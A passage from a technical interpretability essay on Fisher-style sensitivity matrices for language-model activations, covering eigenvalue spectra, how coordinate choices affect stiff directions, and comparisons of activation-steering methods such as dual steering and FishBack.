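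The formula is least reliable along sloppy directions. The quadratic term is tiny there, so the terms that the formula leaves out can exceed it after only a small change in the activation. Wang and colleagues prove that the formula is accurate within a certain radius of the original activation, but the radius in their proof shrinks in proportion to the smallest eigenvalue.

Suppose the three-token model is slightly nonlinear, so that moving the second neuron by a distance s also changes the logits by s² × (3, −3, 0). This doesn't affect G, but at a step of 0.1 it adds about 0.0003 nats to a predicted change in the output of 0.0001 nats, making the actual change four times the prediction. Along the first neuron, an extra 0.0003 nats would be an error of only 1%. A large eigenvalue is therefore stronger evidence that a direction matters than a small eigenvalue is that it doesn't.

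### Four versions of the sensitivity matrix

Researchers look for sensitive directions in different ways, which can give opposite answers. Some use the matrix JᵀJ, which measures how far a later vector moves and leaves out H. Others use G, which they compute at one input, average over many inputs, or build once from averaged Jacobians.

To see how, add a third neuron to the example that raises all three logits by 5. Then add a second prompt on which the first neuron has the reverse effect, (−3, 3, 0), while everything else stays the same. In all four versions the matrix is diagonal, so each neuron is an eigenvector with the following eigenvalue:

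| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JᵀJ to the logits, at one prompt | 18 | 0.06 | 75 |
| G at one prompt | 6 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average of G over both prompts | 6 | 0.02 | 0 |
| G from the averaged Jacobian | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The main argument for including H is that JᵀJ alone gives the third neuron as the stiffest direction, although that neuron has no effect on the prediction. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) applies the same mathematics to the embedded words of a prompt. It compares three ways of measuring change in the output probabilities and finds that only the Fisher version matches the divergence between the predictions.

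JᵀJ is still useful when its target is a later hidden layer. G at the last token covers only the next prediction, so a direction that stores information for a word ten tokens later looks sloppy. That information may well change the activations at a later layer, in which case JᵀJ would detect it. This is an advantage when searching for features, because a feature can be part of the model's computation without affecting the next token.

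The average of G over inputs measures how much a step changes the output on a typical input. Picozzi averages G over four reference prompts to find changes that should disturb the output on all of them as little as possible. A direction that is stiff on only a few inputs can fail to stand out in the average, but the measured effects on different inputs cannot cancel, because none is negative.

Averaged Jacobians can cancel. In the table, the first neuron has a strong effect on both prompts, but the effects have opposite signs, so the averaged Jacobian contains a column of zeros. The second neuron then looks like the stiffest of the three, although its effect on either prompt is 300 times weaker. If H is the same on every input and J̄ is the averaged Jacobian, the general relation is

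average of JᵀHJ = J̄ᵀHJ̄ + average of (J − J̄)ᵀH(J − J̄)

The last term is never negative in any direction, so averaging the Jacobians first can only reduce the apparent sensitivity. The average keeps the effects that point the same way on most inputs. Averaging might suit a feature such as "the text is in French", which should favour French words almost everywhere, but it would suit negation much less, because a negation direction could favour "yes" after one question and "no" after another.

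### Finding stiff directions without building G

The most direct method is to compute J in full. Each backward pass gives one row, so the number of passes equals the length of the final vector, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small and 4,096 for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes up only about 67 megabytes, but computing it takes 4,096 backward passes for each activation.

Fortunately, the usual methods for finding leading eigenvectors never need G itself. They only need to multiply it by a vector v, and this takes three operations:

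1. Compute Jv, the effect of v on the final vector. Wang and colleagues run the remaining layers twice, once from h + εv and once from h − εv with ε = 0.0001, and divide the difference by 2ε.
2. Multiply by H. This means computing the change in each logit, subtracting the average change, weighting by the probabilities and adding up the unembedding rows with those weights.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ, which takes one backward pass.

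In the original three-token model, v = (1, 0) produces the logit change (3, −3, 0). The average of these entries is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and weighting each entry by one third gives (1, −1, 0). Multiplying by the two columns gives 3 × 1 + (−3) × (−1) = 6 and 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0. The result, (6, 0), is six times v, as expected for an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6.

Repeating this product finds the stiffest direction. Starting from (1, 1), one multiplication gives (6, 0.02) and a second gives (36, 0.0004), so the sloppy component nearly disappears. This method, power iteration, is slow when the two largest eigenvalues are close together, and it finds only one direction at a time. Lanczos iteration instead keeps all the vectors v, Gv, G²v and so on, makes them orthogonal, and solves a small eigenvalue problem in the space they span. A few dozen products can then give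 good estimates of several leading eigenvectors.

Trying random directions works badly. Liu and colleagues show that the average effect of a random step of length ε is ε²/2 times the average eigenvalue. If one of 4,096 eigenvalues were 6 and the rest were zero, a random step would on average have 1/4,096 of the effect of an equally long step along the stiff direction. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about using random vectors to estimate the largest eigenvalue, but their solution relies on a classifier having few classes. With ten classes, the eigenvalues above zero match those of a 10 × 10 matrix, which is easy to handle. A language model usually has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations, so this shortcut helps only if the researcher discards most of the tokens.

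Multiplying a random vector by G produces a vector that lies mostly along the stiff directions. Wang and colleagues use this for their 8-billion-parameter models. They multiply G by 70 random vectors, build an orthogonal basis from the results, multiply G by each basis vector and find the eigenvectors of the resulting 70 × 70 matrix. They aim for the 50 leading directions and use the other 20 vectors as a margin for error. The method works well if the eigenvalues fall quickly, but it doesn't measure the thousands of directions outside the basis, which are probably less stiff.

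### What this costs for a large model

The randomised method needs 140 products per activation. Wang and colleagues estimate that these take roughly 280 partial forward passes, each starting at the layer of interest. This estimate seems to leave out the 140 backward passes that the products also require. Including them brings the total to 420 passes, about a tenth of the 4,096 needed for the full Jacobian.

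They save more computation by reusing the Jacobian, J. Their steering method moves an activation in 30 small steps, and although J in principle changes at each step, they compute it only at the starting point and update H as the probabilities change. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much computation and, more surprisingly, was less accurate. They attribute this to noise in the repeated estimates, which suggests that we should also be somewhat cautious about individual eigenvectors from a single randomised run.

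Another shortcut is to include in H only the 1,000 most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues say that these carry almost all of its weight, but they chose prompts on which the three most likely tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.7. Ordinary text can be much less predictable. In Picozzi's experiments on other models, the 512 most likely tokens held 90% of the probability on average, and the top 1,024 held less than 99% on 94% of the prompts. Leaving out the other tokens may have only a limited effect, since Picozzi found the same overall pattern in the second to the 80th eigenvalue when he used the full vocabulary. His exact version of the product avoids the problem by using every token.

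Wang and colleagues used 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases on Llama-3-8B and 30.8 for 900 cases on Qwen3-8B, or about one and a half to two minutes per case, including steering. GPT-2 Small took longer, about three minutes per case, because they computed its matrix exactly at every step. This is fast enough to study hundreds of activations in a large model. A million activations at the Llama rate would take 24,000 GPU-hours, so anyone who wants to average G over a large body of text needs an estimate that takes less compute or has to use a small sample.

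## Are the sensitivity spectra of language models sloppy?

Language models are much more sensitive to changes in some activation directions than in others, but their spectra don't quite match those of the biological models that were first called sloppy. In those models, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before it by about the same factor. At the last activation of a language model, the eigenvalues fall much more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over their rank. Sensitivity is more uneven at earlier layers, where the exact shape of the spectrum is less clear.

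### The spectrum at the last activation

No layers remain after the last activation, so the Jacobian drops out and G equals H, the covariance of the unembedding rows under the predicted probabilities. Picozzi computed the eigenvalues of H for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Between ranks 2 and 80, the eigenvalue at rank k is roughly proportional to 1/k^β, with β close to 1. Models from several families fit this pattern, including Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. The median β was about 1.15 across 72 spectra that Picozzi computed from nine models using the full vocabulary.

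The table compares a one-over-rank spectrum with one that loses half a decade per rank, as a sloppy model might. Both start at 1.

| Rank | One over rank | Half a decade per rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

Between ranks 1 and 100, the first spectrum falls a hundredfold (or about 200-fold if β is 1.15), while the second falls by nearly fifty orders of magnitude. In the second spectrum, the top five directions account for 99.7% of the sum of the eigenvalues. In the six language models for which Picozzi reports this share, the top five account for 55% on natural text. The sum determines the average effect of a small random step, so in these models the hundreds of directions after the fifth contribute almost half of that effect.

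One way to count the directions that matter is the effective dimension:

N(α) = Σ λₖ / (λₖ + α)

A direction adds almost 1 to the count if its eigenvalue λₖ is far above α, one half if λₖ equals α, and almost 0 if λₖ is far below α. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses half of the same quantity to count constrained directions among a model's parameters.

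The researcher has to choose α, and the effective dimension of a one-over-rank spectrum depends strongly on that choice. With 1,000 dimensions, it is about 239 when α is a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue and 693 when α is ten times smaller. For the spectrum that falls by half a decade per rank, the same change in α raises the effective dimension only from 4.5 to 6.5.

### How next-token probabilities shape the spectrum

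Much of the spectrum at the last activation arises because a few next tokens are likely and most are not. If the unembedding rows were orthonormal, the kth eigenvalue of H would lie between the kth and (k+1)th largest next-token probabilities. For top probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the first eigenvalue would lie between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second between 0.1 and 0.2.

Real unembedding rows can't all be at right angles to each other, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions. Picozzi still predicts the spectrum in much the same way. He rescales the rows so that they spread equally in every direction, then multiplies each token's probability by the squared distance of its row from the average row. The kth largest result is his prediction for the kth eigenvalue. He fixed this method before computing the spectra of nine further models from five families.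 Between ranks 8 and 32, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23.

In a separate comparison of 14 models from seven families, the probabilities alone predicted the effective dimension better than the probabilities and rows together, but the rows helped predict how steeply the eigenvalues fall. Both results held in every family. The number of directions that matter at the last activation therefore seems to depend mainly on how many next tokens are plausible.

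This weakens the case for treating stiff directions at the last activation as features, because a direction can be stiff there just because it separates two likely next words.

The hierarchy doesn't depend on a learned arrangement of the rows either. In a synthetic test, Picozzi drew 512 random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions and assigned them unequal probabilities. The eigenvalues again fell at about the same rate as the probabilities. (When he made the directions strongly aligned with one another, they no longer did.)

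But unequal probabilities are essential, and a real model has to learn them. An untrained model gives all tokens fairly similar probabilities. By random-matrix theory, the largest eigenvalue is only about 1.8 times the smallest for 50,000 random rows in 1,024 dimensions with exactly equal probabilities.

### Sensitivity at earlier layers

At a middle layer, G also includes the Jacobian of all later layers, which makes G more uneven. Wang and colleagues describe the exact G of GPT-2 Small as highly anisotropic (sensitivity differs greatly between directions) and rank-deficient (some directions have no effect on the output to second order).

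This matters in practice for steering. Wang and colleagues steered models to change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", using either steps that took G into account or steps that treated all directions as equally sensitive. For the same change in the verb, the second method disturbed unrelated predictions more, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The factor would be 1 if all directions were equally sensitive.

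Picozzi made a similar comparison in 11 models, using smaller steps and other tasks. The average factor was 11.8 a quarter of the way through the network, 11.1 halfway through and 6.6 at three quarters. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the factor also depends on how the desired change lies relative to the stiff directions. But Picozzi's figures suggest that sensitivity becomes more even towards the output.

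Picozzi also reports that the largest eigenvalue of G is about 10^5 to 10^7 times the smallest. This resembles the range in the biological models, but those had far fewer parameters than a layer has dimensions. If 1,000 eigenvalues were spread evenly on a log scale over a factor of 10^6, each would be only 1.4% smaller than the one before. The range also depends entirely on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and ratios near 10^7 approach the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, which has about seven significant digits.

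In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured sensitivity across all the layers of three large models by computing each layer's Jacobian on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and multiplying the Jacobians together. They measured change by Euclidean distance in the final residual stream, so their results describe JᵀJ and leave out H.

Their summary statistic is the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10, and ten unequal ones give less.

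In Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma 4 E4B, it is 5.9 for all 42 layers together. A one-over-rank spectrum with 4,096 dimensions would have an effective rank of about 430, so the spectrum for the product of all the layers is far more uneven than one-over-rank. A log-even spectrum in which each squared singular value is two thirds of the one before would have an effective rank of 6.75. Many other shapes have the same effective rank, so the effective rank alone isn't enough to conclude that the spectrum is log-even.

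Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven input directions survive to the end, and that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry. That seems too strong. In the log-even example, a change along the 20th direction is stretched about 2% as much as a change along the first. If the first stretch is very large, 2% of it may be enough for the network to use. Effective rank measures how unequally the network stretches different directions, and it doesn't limit how many the network can use.

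The sensitivity spectra of activations are therefore sloppy in the broad sense that a few directions matter much more than most others, with a long tail of weaker ones. A narrower definition also requires the eigenvalues to be spaced evenly on a log scale. The spectrum at the last activation doesn't meet that definition, and it is still unknown whether the spectra at earlier layers do.

### Directions that the architecture makes sloppy

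Some directions are sloppy whatever the model has learned. Before the unembedding, a transformer normalises its final residual-stream vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector's length therefore has no effect on the output, and the eigenvalue in that direction is zero. LayerNorm, the form of normalisation in GPT-2 and Pythia, also subtracts the average entry, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect either. (Picozzi's spectra describe the activation after this step.)

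These zeros are exact, but they account for only two of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the other sloppy directions need another explanation.

At a middle layer, an activation's length does have some effect, because each later layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its result to the unnormalised stream. If the length grows from 20 to 21, the next layer computes the same update, but that update is about 5% smaller relative to the activation, which slightly changes the direction of the sum.

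Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, measured the difference in Pythia-410M. They either changed the length of the activations or rotated them in a random direction, and they made both changes the same size. They did this at layers 8 to 15, where activations are typically 15 to 25 units long, and recorded how much the model's loss on 281 sentences rose:

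| Size of change | Loss increase from length | Loss increase from rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

So for small changes, length is a much sloppier direction than a typical rotation. The difference nearly disappears for large changes, partly because the loss after a rotation levels off once the predictions are close to useless.

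The order reversed when Vardhan and Teja tested grammar. They gave the model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject, and checked whether it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability. Its accuracy was normally 89.5%. Length changes of size 5 lowered this by 20.4 percentage points, and rotations of the same size lowered it by 1.6. Rotations may do less harm here because they damage the probabilities of both sentences in a similar way, so much of the damage cancels in the comparison. A direction that is sloppy for the average loss can still matter for a particular ability.

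Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, a normalisation that rescales the activation without subtracting its average, so their figures for Pythia may not apply to Llama and other recent models that use RMSNorm.

### What remains in an untrained network

The best way to separate the effects of learning from those of architecture is to run the same measurement on a network with random weights. Fernando and Guitchounts did this with OLMo 3 7B, whose activations also have 4,096 dimensions and whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training.

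| OLMo 3 7B | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| Untrained, last layer only | about 4,006 |
| Untrained, all layers | about 326 |
| Trained, all layers | about 42 |

A single untrained layer treats nearly all directions alike, because it mostly copies the residual stream and adds a small update. Multiplying all the layers together reduces the effective rank about twelvefold without any learning, since small inequalities build up from layer to layer. Training reduces it by a further factor of about eight. (Fernando and Guitchounts describe the drop as two orders of magnitude, but that is true only if the starting point is the single untrained layer.)

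Training does make sensitivity much more uneven, but a substantial hierarchy exists before the model has learned anything. So even if a few directions dominate, they may not represent learned concepts. A fair test would compare them with the leading directions of the same network before training.

Fernando and Guitchounts also found that training mostly adds one-way connections between directions. For example, a layer that turns the activation (a, b) into (a + 5b, b) has a one-way connection from b to a, so a change in b also changes a by five times as much. Both eigenvalues of the layer's Jacobian are 1, but it stretches changes in one direction by a factor of 5.2 and shrinks changes in another to 0.19 of their length.

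Removing these connections from every layer of Llama while keeping the Jacobians' eigenvalues the same raised the effective rank of the whole product from 7.1 to 45.4. Doubling the strength of the connections lowered it to 2.5. In untrained OLMo, changing the connections had almost no effect. This is good evidence that training builds much of the unevenness into the way layers combine directions, although it doesn't show what any of those directions mean.

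### Is there a gap between features and the rest?

If a model used only 50 features at some layer, its spectrum might have 50 large eigenvalues followed by a sudden drop. Researchers could then count the features by counting the eigenvalues before the drop.

The spectra at the last activation have no such drop. If the eigenvalues fall as one over rank, ten directions are at least a tenth as stiff as the first, 100 are at least a hundredth as stiff, and 1,000 at least a thousandth. Any count of stiff directions is therefore as arbitrary as in the biological models.

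Picozzi found that all of the spectra bend, becoming steeper at some point, and that a single power law best described fewer than 7% of them. Past the bend, β is typically 1.73, so each time the rank doubles, the eigenvalue falls to about 30% of its value instead of about half.

The tail steepens after the bend mainly because the least likely tokens have even lower probabilities than a power law would give them. The steeper tail remained when Picozzi kept the real token probabilities but replaced the unembedding rows with random ones, and it disappeared when he used random rows with probabilities that followed an exact power law. The position of the bend also depends heavily on the width of the model, since it appears around rank 264 to 319 in models with 768 dimensions and around 597 to 718 in models with 2,048. It would therefore be a mistake to read the bend as the edge of a set of features.

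Averaging over many inputs doesn't produce an obvious boundary either. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to the final layer over 1,000 prompts. They found that the singular values fall rapidly, but had to choose by experiment how many of the most sensitive directions to keep before training an SAE. They tried cutoffs from 768 to 1,792 and settled on 1,536, two thirds of the 2,304 dimensions.

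A model could have thousands of distinct features and still have a smooth spectrum, if their importance declines gradually from one to the next. The number of features would then have to come from some other test, such as whether each direction has a recognisable meaning.

The lack of gaps also worsens a problem seen in the biological models, that eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues mix easily. In a one-over-rank spectrum, the 50th and 51st eigenvalues differ by 2%, and changing the matrix by 0.04% of the largest eigenvalue can rotate their eigenvectors into each other by about 30 degrees. In a spectrum that loses half a decade per rank, neighbouring eigenvalues differ by a factor of three, so a change small compared with those eigenvalues would hardly mix their eigenvectors. Anyone interpreting the 50th stiffest direction of a language model may therefore be looking at an arbitrary mixture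 of several neighbouring directions.

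## Do the stiff directions depend on the choice of coordinates?

The stiff directions do depend on the choice of coordinates. A direction is stiff if a step of length one along it changes the output a lot, so finding stiff directions requires a definition of length. The matrix G doesn't provide one, because it measures only the effect on the output. Most work on activations uses Euclidean length, computed from the layer's activation values, but a network could have different values there and give exactly the same outputs.

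### A change of units can reverse the order

In the three-token example, G has 6 and 0.02 on its diagonal, so the first neuron is much stiffer than the second. Suppose we divide the second neuron's activation by 20 and multiply the weights that read it by 20. The network's predictions stay the same for every input, but one unit of the second neuron's activation now equals 20 of the old units. The effect of a step grows with the square of its length, so the neuron's entry in G becomes 0.02 × 20² = 8, which makes the second neuron stiffer than the first.

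Both matrices are correct. A step of 0.1 in the new units is a step of 2 in the old ones, and either calculation gives 0.04 nats. The matrices give the same effect for any particular change, but a step of length one is a different change in each set of units.

Here the rescaling only reorders the two directions because G is diagonal. In general, rescaling also changes where the directions point. In the earlier two-neuron example with entries of 50.5 and 49.5, the stiffest direction raised both neurons equally. If we measure the second neuron in units ten times as large, the stiffest direction, converted back to the old units, lies within one degree of the second neuron's axis.

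Replacing the activation h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate turns G into A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹. Only the zero eigenvalues are certain to stay the same, because a change in activation that doesn't affect the output in one coordinate system doesn't affect it in any other. How the other directions rank by stiffness, and whether two of them are at right angles, depends on A.

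### Adding a second matrix

*The geometry of sloppiness* (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2016) makes the dependence on coordinates explicit by redefining sloppiness as a comparison between two distances in parameter space. One distance measures how much a change in the parameters affects the data, and the researcher chooses the other as a reference. The usual measure of sloppiness, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, implicitly uses Euclidean distance as the reference.

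The same idea works for activations. Let R be a matrix that acts as a ruler, so that a step v has squared length vᵀRv. The stiff directions are then the solutions of

Gv = λRv

with large λ. For the Euclidean ruler, R is the identity matrix and this is the ordinary eigenvalue problem. After the change of units above, the same ruler has 1 and 400 on its diagonal, because one new unit of the second neuron is 20 old units long. The stiffnesses are 6/1 = 6 and 8/400 = 0.02, as they were at the start.

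Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, prove a general version of this for the Hessian of the training loss. Researchers had tried to predict how well a network generalises from the flatness of the minimum it reaches, but the usual measures of flatness change with the coordinates. The paper traces this problem to the metric, which defines distances in parameter space. Researchers leave the metric out of the formula because it is the identity in the original coordinates, and then do not transform it when they change coordinates. The eigenvalues stay the same if the metric is transformed along with the Hessian.

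This works for every valid ruler, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Two researchers could use different valid rulers and find different stiff directions in the same network.

*Causal Geometry* (Chvykov and Hoel, 2020) bases the metric on what an experimenter can control. Its example is a sum of two exponentials that describes the total population of two species of bacteria, which die at different rates under two antibiotics. The experimenter sees only this total. If each antibiotic acts mainly on one species, the most informative model treats the species separately over a range of measurement times. If each antibiotic affects both species, that model is never the most informative, even though the bacteria are the same. This principle suits a laboratory, but it does not help much with a network, because a researcher can set any activation to almost any value.

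### Three possible rulers

The Euclidean ruler is the simplest and needs no data. It gives a one-unit change the same length in every direction, even if normal activations vary by 50 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another.

A ruler based on the covariance of activations corrects for this by measuring each step in standard deviations. If Σ is the covariance matrix, the ruler is R = Σ⁻¹. Suppose the second neuron in the example has a standard deviation of 20 over ordinary text and the first has a standard deviation of 1. Their stiffnesses are then 8 and 6, whatever units we use. If the second neuron's standard deviation is only 5, its stiffness is 0.5. (The local interaction basis, a method for finding features, uses covariance in a similar way.)

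The disadvantage is that the covariance depends on which texts the researcher runs, which brings back some of the problems that the derivative-based approach was meant to avoid. The problem is worst for rare features. A feature that adds 10 to an activation on one token in 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A step of one standard deviation is a hundredth of the feature's real size and has about a ten-thousandth of its effect, so the feature looks sloppy even if it has a large effect whenever it appears.

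The third option is to derive the measure of distance from the model's weights. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reviews one such measure, the causal inner product, which Kiho Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses the covariance of the unembedding rows, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. The length it assigns to a step at the last activation is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes the step causes. H would equal this covariance if the model gave every token the same probability, so the stiff directions under this measure are those where a step affects the actual prediction much more than it would affect a uniform one.

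This ruler doesn't depend on the data or the coordinates. Picozzi's rescaling of the unembedding rows works in much the same way, so the roughly one-over-rank pattern he found isn't caused by the choice of units in the last layer.

There is some evidence that the causal inner product also helps with interpretation. When *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a dictionary on unembedding rows without first rescaling them using this inner product, the features had no coherent meaning. Park and colleagues had also reported that concepts which can vary independently are orthogonal under the causal inner product, but this argument for it is weaker than it seemed, because *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites later work showing that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between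 two random directions is typically only about 0.016.

The causal inner product also applies only to the last activation. To use it at a middle layer, a researcher would have to carry it back through the Jacobian, which changes with the input.

### Does training make the coordinates less arbitrary?

The best argument for using Euclidean distance is that nobody trains a network in randomly stretched coordinates. Initial weights usually come from a distribution that treats all directions alike. Ordinary gradient descent also depends on the coordinates, since stretching them before training changes the path it follows.

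Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, limits how far a single neuron's scale can drift. Dividing a ReLU neuron's input by 20 divides its output by 20, so dividing its incoming weights by 20 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 20 leaves the network's function unchanged. If each set of weights had a total squared size of 1, the totals become 0.0025 and 400. Weight decay penalizes the sum of these totals, which pushes the network back towards the balanced version.

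For the residual stream, normalisation provides a stronger argument. RMSNorm divides an activation by a quantity proportional to its Euclidean length. Rotating the whole stream keeps that length the same, and the surrounding weights can absorb the rotation once the layer's learned scale factors have been moved into the next weights. Stretching one axis changes the length, and ordinary weights generally can't undo the effect. A transformer with RMSNorm therefore stays the same kind of network if we rotate its residual stream or rescale all of it, but not if we stretch individual directions. Neither rotation nor uniform rescaling changes which directions are stiff under the Euclidean ruler.

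This makes Euclidean distance a reasonable default for the residual stream, much as physical reaction rates gave Gutenkunst and colleagues a reason to prefer certain parameters. But normalisation depends only on an activation's length. A unit step may still affect later layers more in some directions than in others, and normalisation doesn't show that the model's features are the directions that are stiff when measured by Euclidean distance.

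Picozzi provides some indirect evidence on how consistent trained coordinates are. He compared how ten independently trained models rank pairs of texts from most to least similar. The average rank correlation between models was 0.62 when he measured similarity by distance between middle-layer activations, and 0.88 when he compared the predicted probabilities. Randomly stretching the activations steadily lowered the first correlation and left the second unchanged.

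Training therefore seems to produce activation distances that are partly consistent across models. The experiment doesn't show how much of this consistency comes from the optimiser, weight decay, normalisation or initialisation. Models with similar distances between texts might also have different stiff directions. A more informative test would be to train the same network from several random starts and check whether its stiff directions respond to the same concepts each time.

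### Reading a concept and changing it

Even if we agree on how to measure distance in activation space, a feature's direction isn't necessarily stiff. One reason is that the direction used to read a concept from an activation can differ from the best direction for changing that concept.

A linear probe reads a concept by multiplying each entry of the activation h by a weight and adding up the results, which gives the score q · h. The list of weights q is a covector, while a change to the activation is a vector. Both are lists of the same length, so they are easy to confuse, but they change differently when the units change. If the second neuron's units become 20 times as large, the vector (1, 20) becomes (1, 1), whereas the covector (1, 1) becomes (1, 20). The change in the score is 21 in either set of units, because the score doesn't depend on the units.

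A contrastive direction is the difference between mean activations on two sets of prompts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that computing it doesn't require an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, whereas principal component analysis does. It argues that common versions of the hypothesis that concepts are directions don't need an inner product either, although much of the evidence for them does, because it consists of cosines and spectra. The proposal that features are stiff directions depends more heavily on the inner product, since "stiff" has no meaning without one.

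Suppose we know q and want to raise its score by an amount ρ while changing the predictions as little as possible. This means minimising ½δᵀGδ subject to q · δ = ρ. At the minimum, Gδ must be proportional to q, because otherwise some adjustment that left the score alone would reduce the cost. The solution is

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Because G⁻¹ divides by the eigenvalues, it shifts the step towards sloppy directions. With G = diag(6, 0.02), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.1, the step δ that changes the output least while satisfying q·δ = ρ is about (0.0003, 0.0997), almost entirely along the sloppy neuron. It changes the output by 0.0001 nats. A step along q that satisfies the same constraint is (0.05, 0.05) and changes the output by 0.0075 nats, about 75 times as much.

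A search limited to the stiffest directions would discard the second neuron, even though it is the best way to change this concept selectively. (This doesn't tell us which direction the network itself uses to represent the concept. That direction could be stiff, sloppy or a mixture.)

Unlike the eigenvectors, G⁻¹q doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In the rescaled example, G is diag(6, 8) and q is (1, 20), so G⁻¹q is (0.17, 2.5). Converted to the old units, this is (0.17, 50), which matches the result in the original coordinates. A researcher who already has a concept can therefore find the smallest change in activations, as measured by G, that shifts the concept by a given amount, without choosing a second way to measure length.

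In practice, G often has eigenvalues at or near zero, so researchers reintroduce a ruler by adding a small multiple of R to make the inverse stable. Picozzi found that transforming R along with the activations reproduced the original step to within 10⁻¹², but that the step changed by an amount comparable to its own size when R was reset to the identity after the transformation.

### Steering at the last activation

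Steering means changing an activation to alter a model's behaviour. A common method adds a probe's weights directly to the activation. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a "type mismatch", because the weights are a covector and the method treats them as a vector.

Their alternative, dual steering, represents the last activation by its dual coordinates, which are the average of the unembedding rows weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. They add the probe to these coordinates and convert the result back to an ordinary activation. For a small step, this is the same as moving along H⁻¹q, which is G⁻¹q at the last activation.

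Suppose a model gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.3, and that its last activation is simply the list of three logits. The probe measures the logit of "mother" minus the logit of "father", and we want to make the two words equally likely:

| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
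| Dual steering | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Ordinary steering raises the logit of "mother" and lowers that of "father" by the same amount. This reduces the two words' combined weight, so "friend" gains probability although it is unrelated to the concept. Dual steering moves probability directly from "father" to "mother".

Park and colleagues prove that, of all the activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions. If the concept and the rest of the meaning separate cleanly, as in the example, dual steering also best preserves the unrelated part of the prediction. The proof assumes a perfect probe, and training on real data does not guarantee one.

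They tested the method on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. On a prompt ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", they steered Gemma from verbs such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains". Ordinary steering assigned the unrelated word "to" substantial probability along the way, while dual steering mostly shifted probability from one verb form to the other. When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from cats to dogs, ordinary steering briefly made a picture of both animals the top result.

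Across the concepts Park and colleagues tried, dual steering preserved unrelated predictions better than ordinary steering, though ordinary steering sometimes came close, particularly when the relevant word pairs already held almost all the probability. Dual steering has trouble when the model is very confident, because H then has almost no variation in the direction of the probe. They handle this by adding a multiple of the identity to H, which moves the measure of distance back toward the Euclidean one.

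### FishBack's test at earlier layers

People usually steer at earlier layers, where G replaces H. Wang and colleagues test whether this change of geometry matters in practice by using their method, FishBack, to change verb forms. For each change ("run" to "runs", "running" or "ran"), they build a probe β at the last activation from a difference in means and carry it back to the layer of interest as q = Jᵀβ. They then use a stabilised version of G⁻¹q to choose the steering direction.

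Following G⁻¹q exactly can change the concept so slowly that it would require impractically large steps, so they fix how much of each step lies along q and take the rest from the part of G⁻¹q at right angles to q. The Euclidean ablation, which treats all directions as equally sensitive, moves along q alone.

Wang and colleagues steer with each method until the new verb forms have 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the combined probability of the old and new forms. They then measure the off-target KL divergence, the change in the relative probabilities of all other tokens. They compare methods at the same target so that no method looks better just because it changed the verb less.

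The table gives each method's off-target divergence divided by FishBack's, so a value above 1 means FishBack had less. The first figure is the median, and the range covers the middle half of cases. CAA adds a difference between mean activations, and ActAdd adds the difference between activations on a single pair of prompts.

| Comparison | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (0.81–3.03) | 2.22 (0.88–5.66) | 1.77 (0.94–5.19) |
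| ActAdd | 6.52 (2.32–30.89) | 3.50 (1.63–10.98) | 2.93 (1.38–8.47) |
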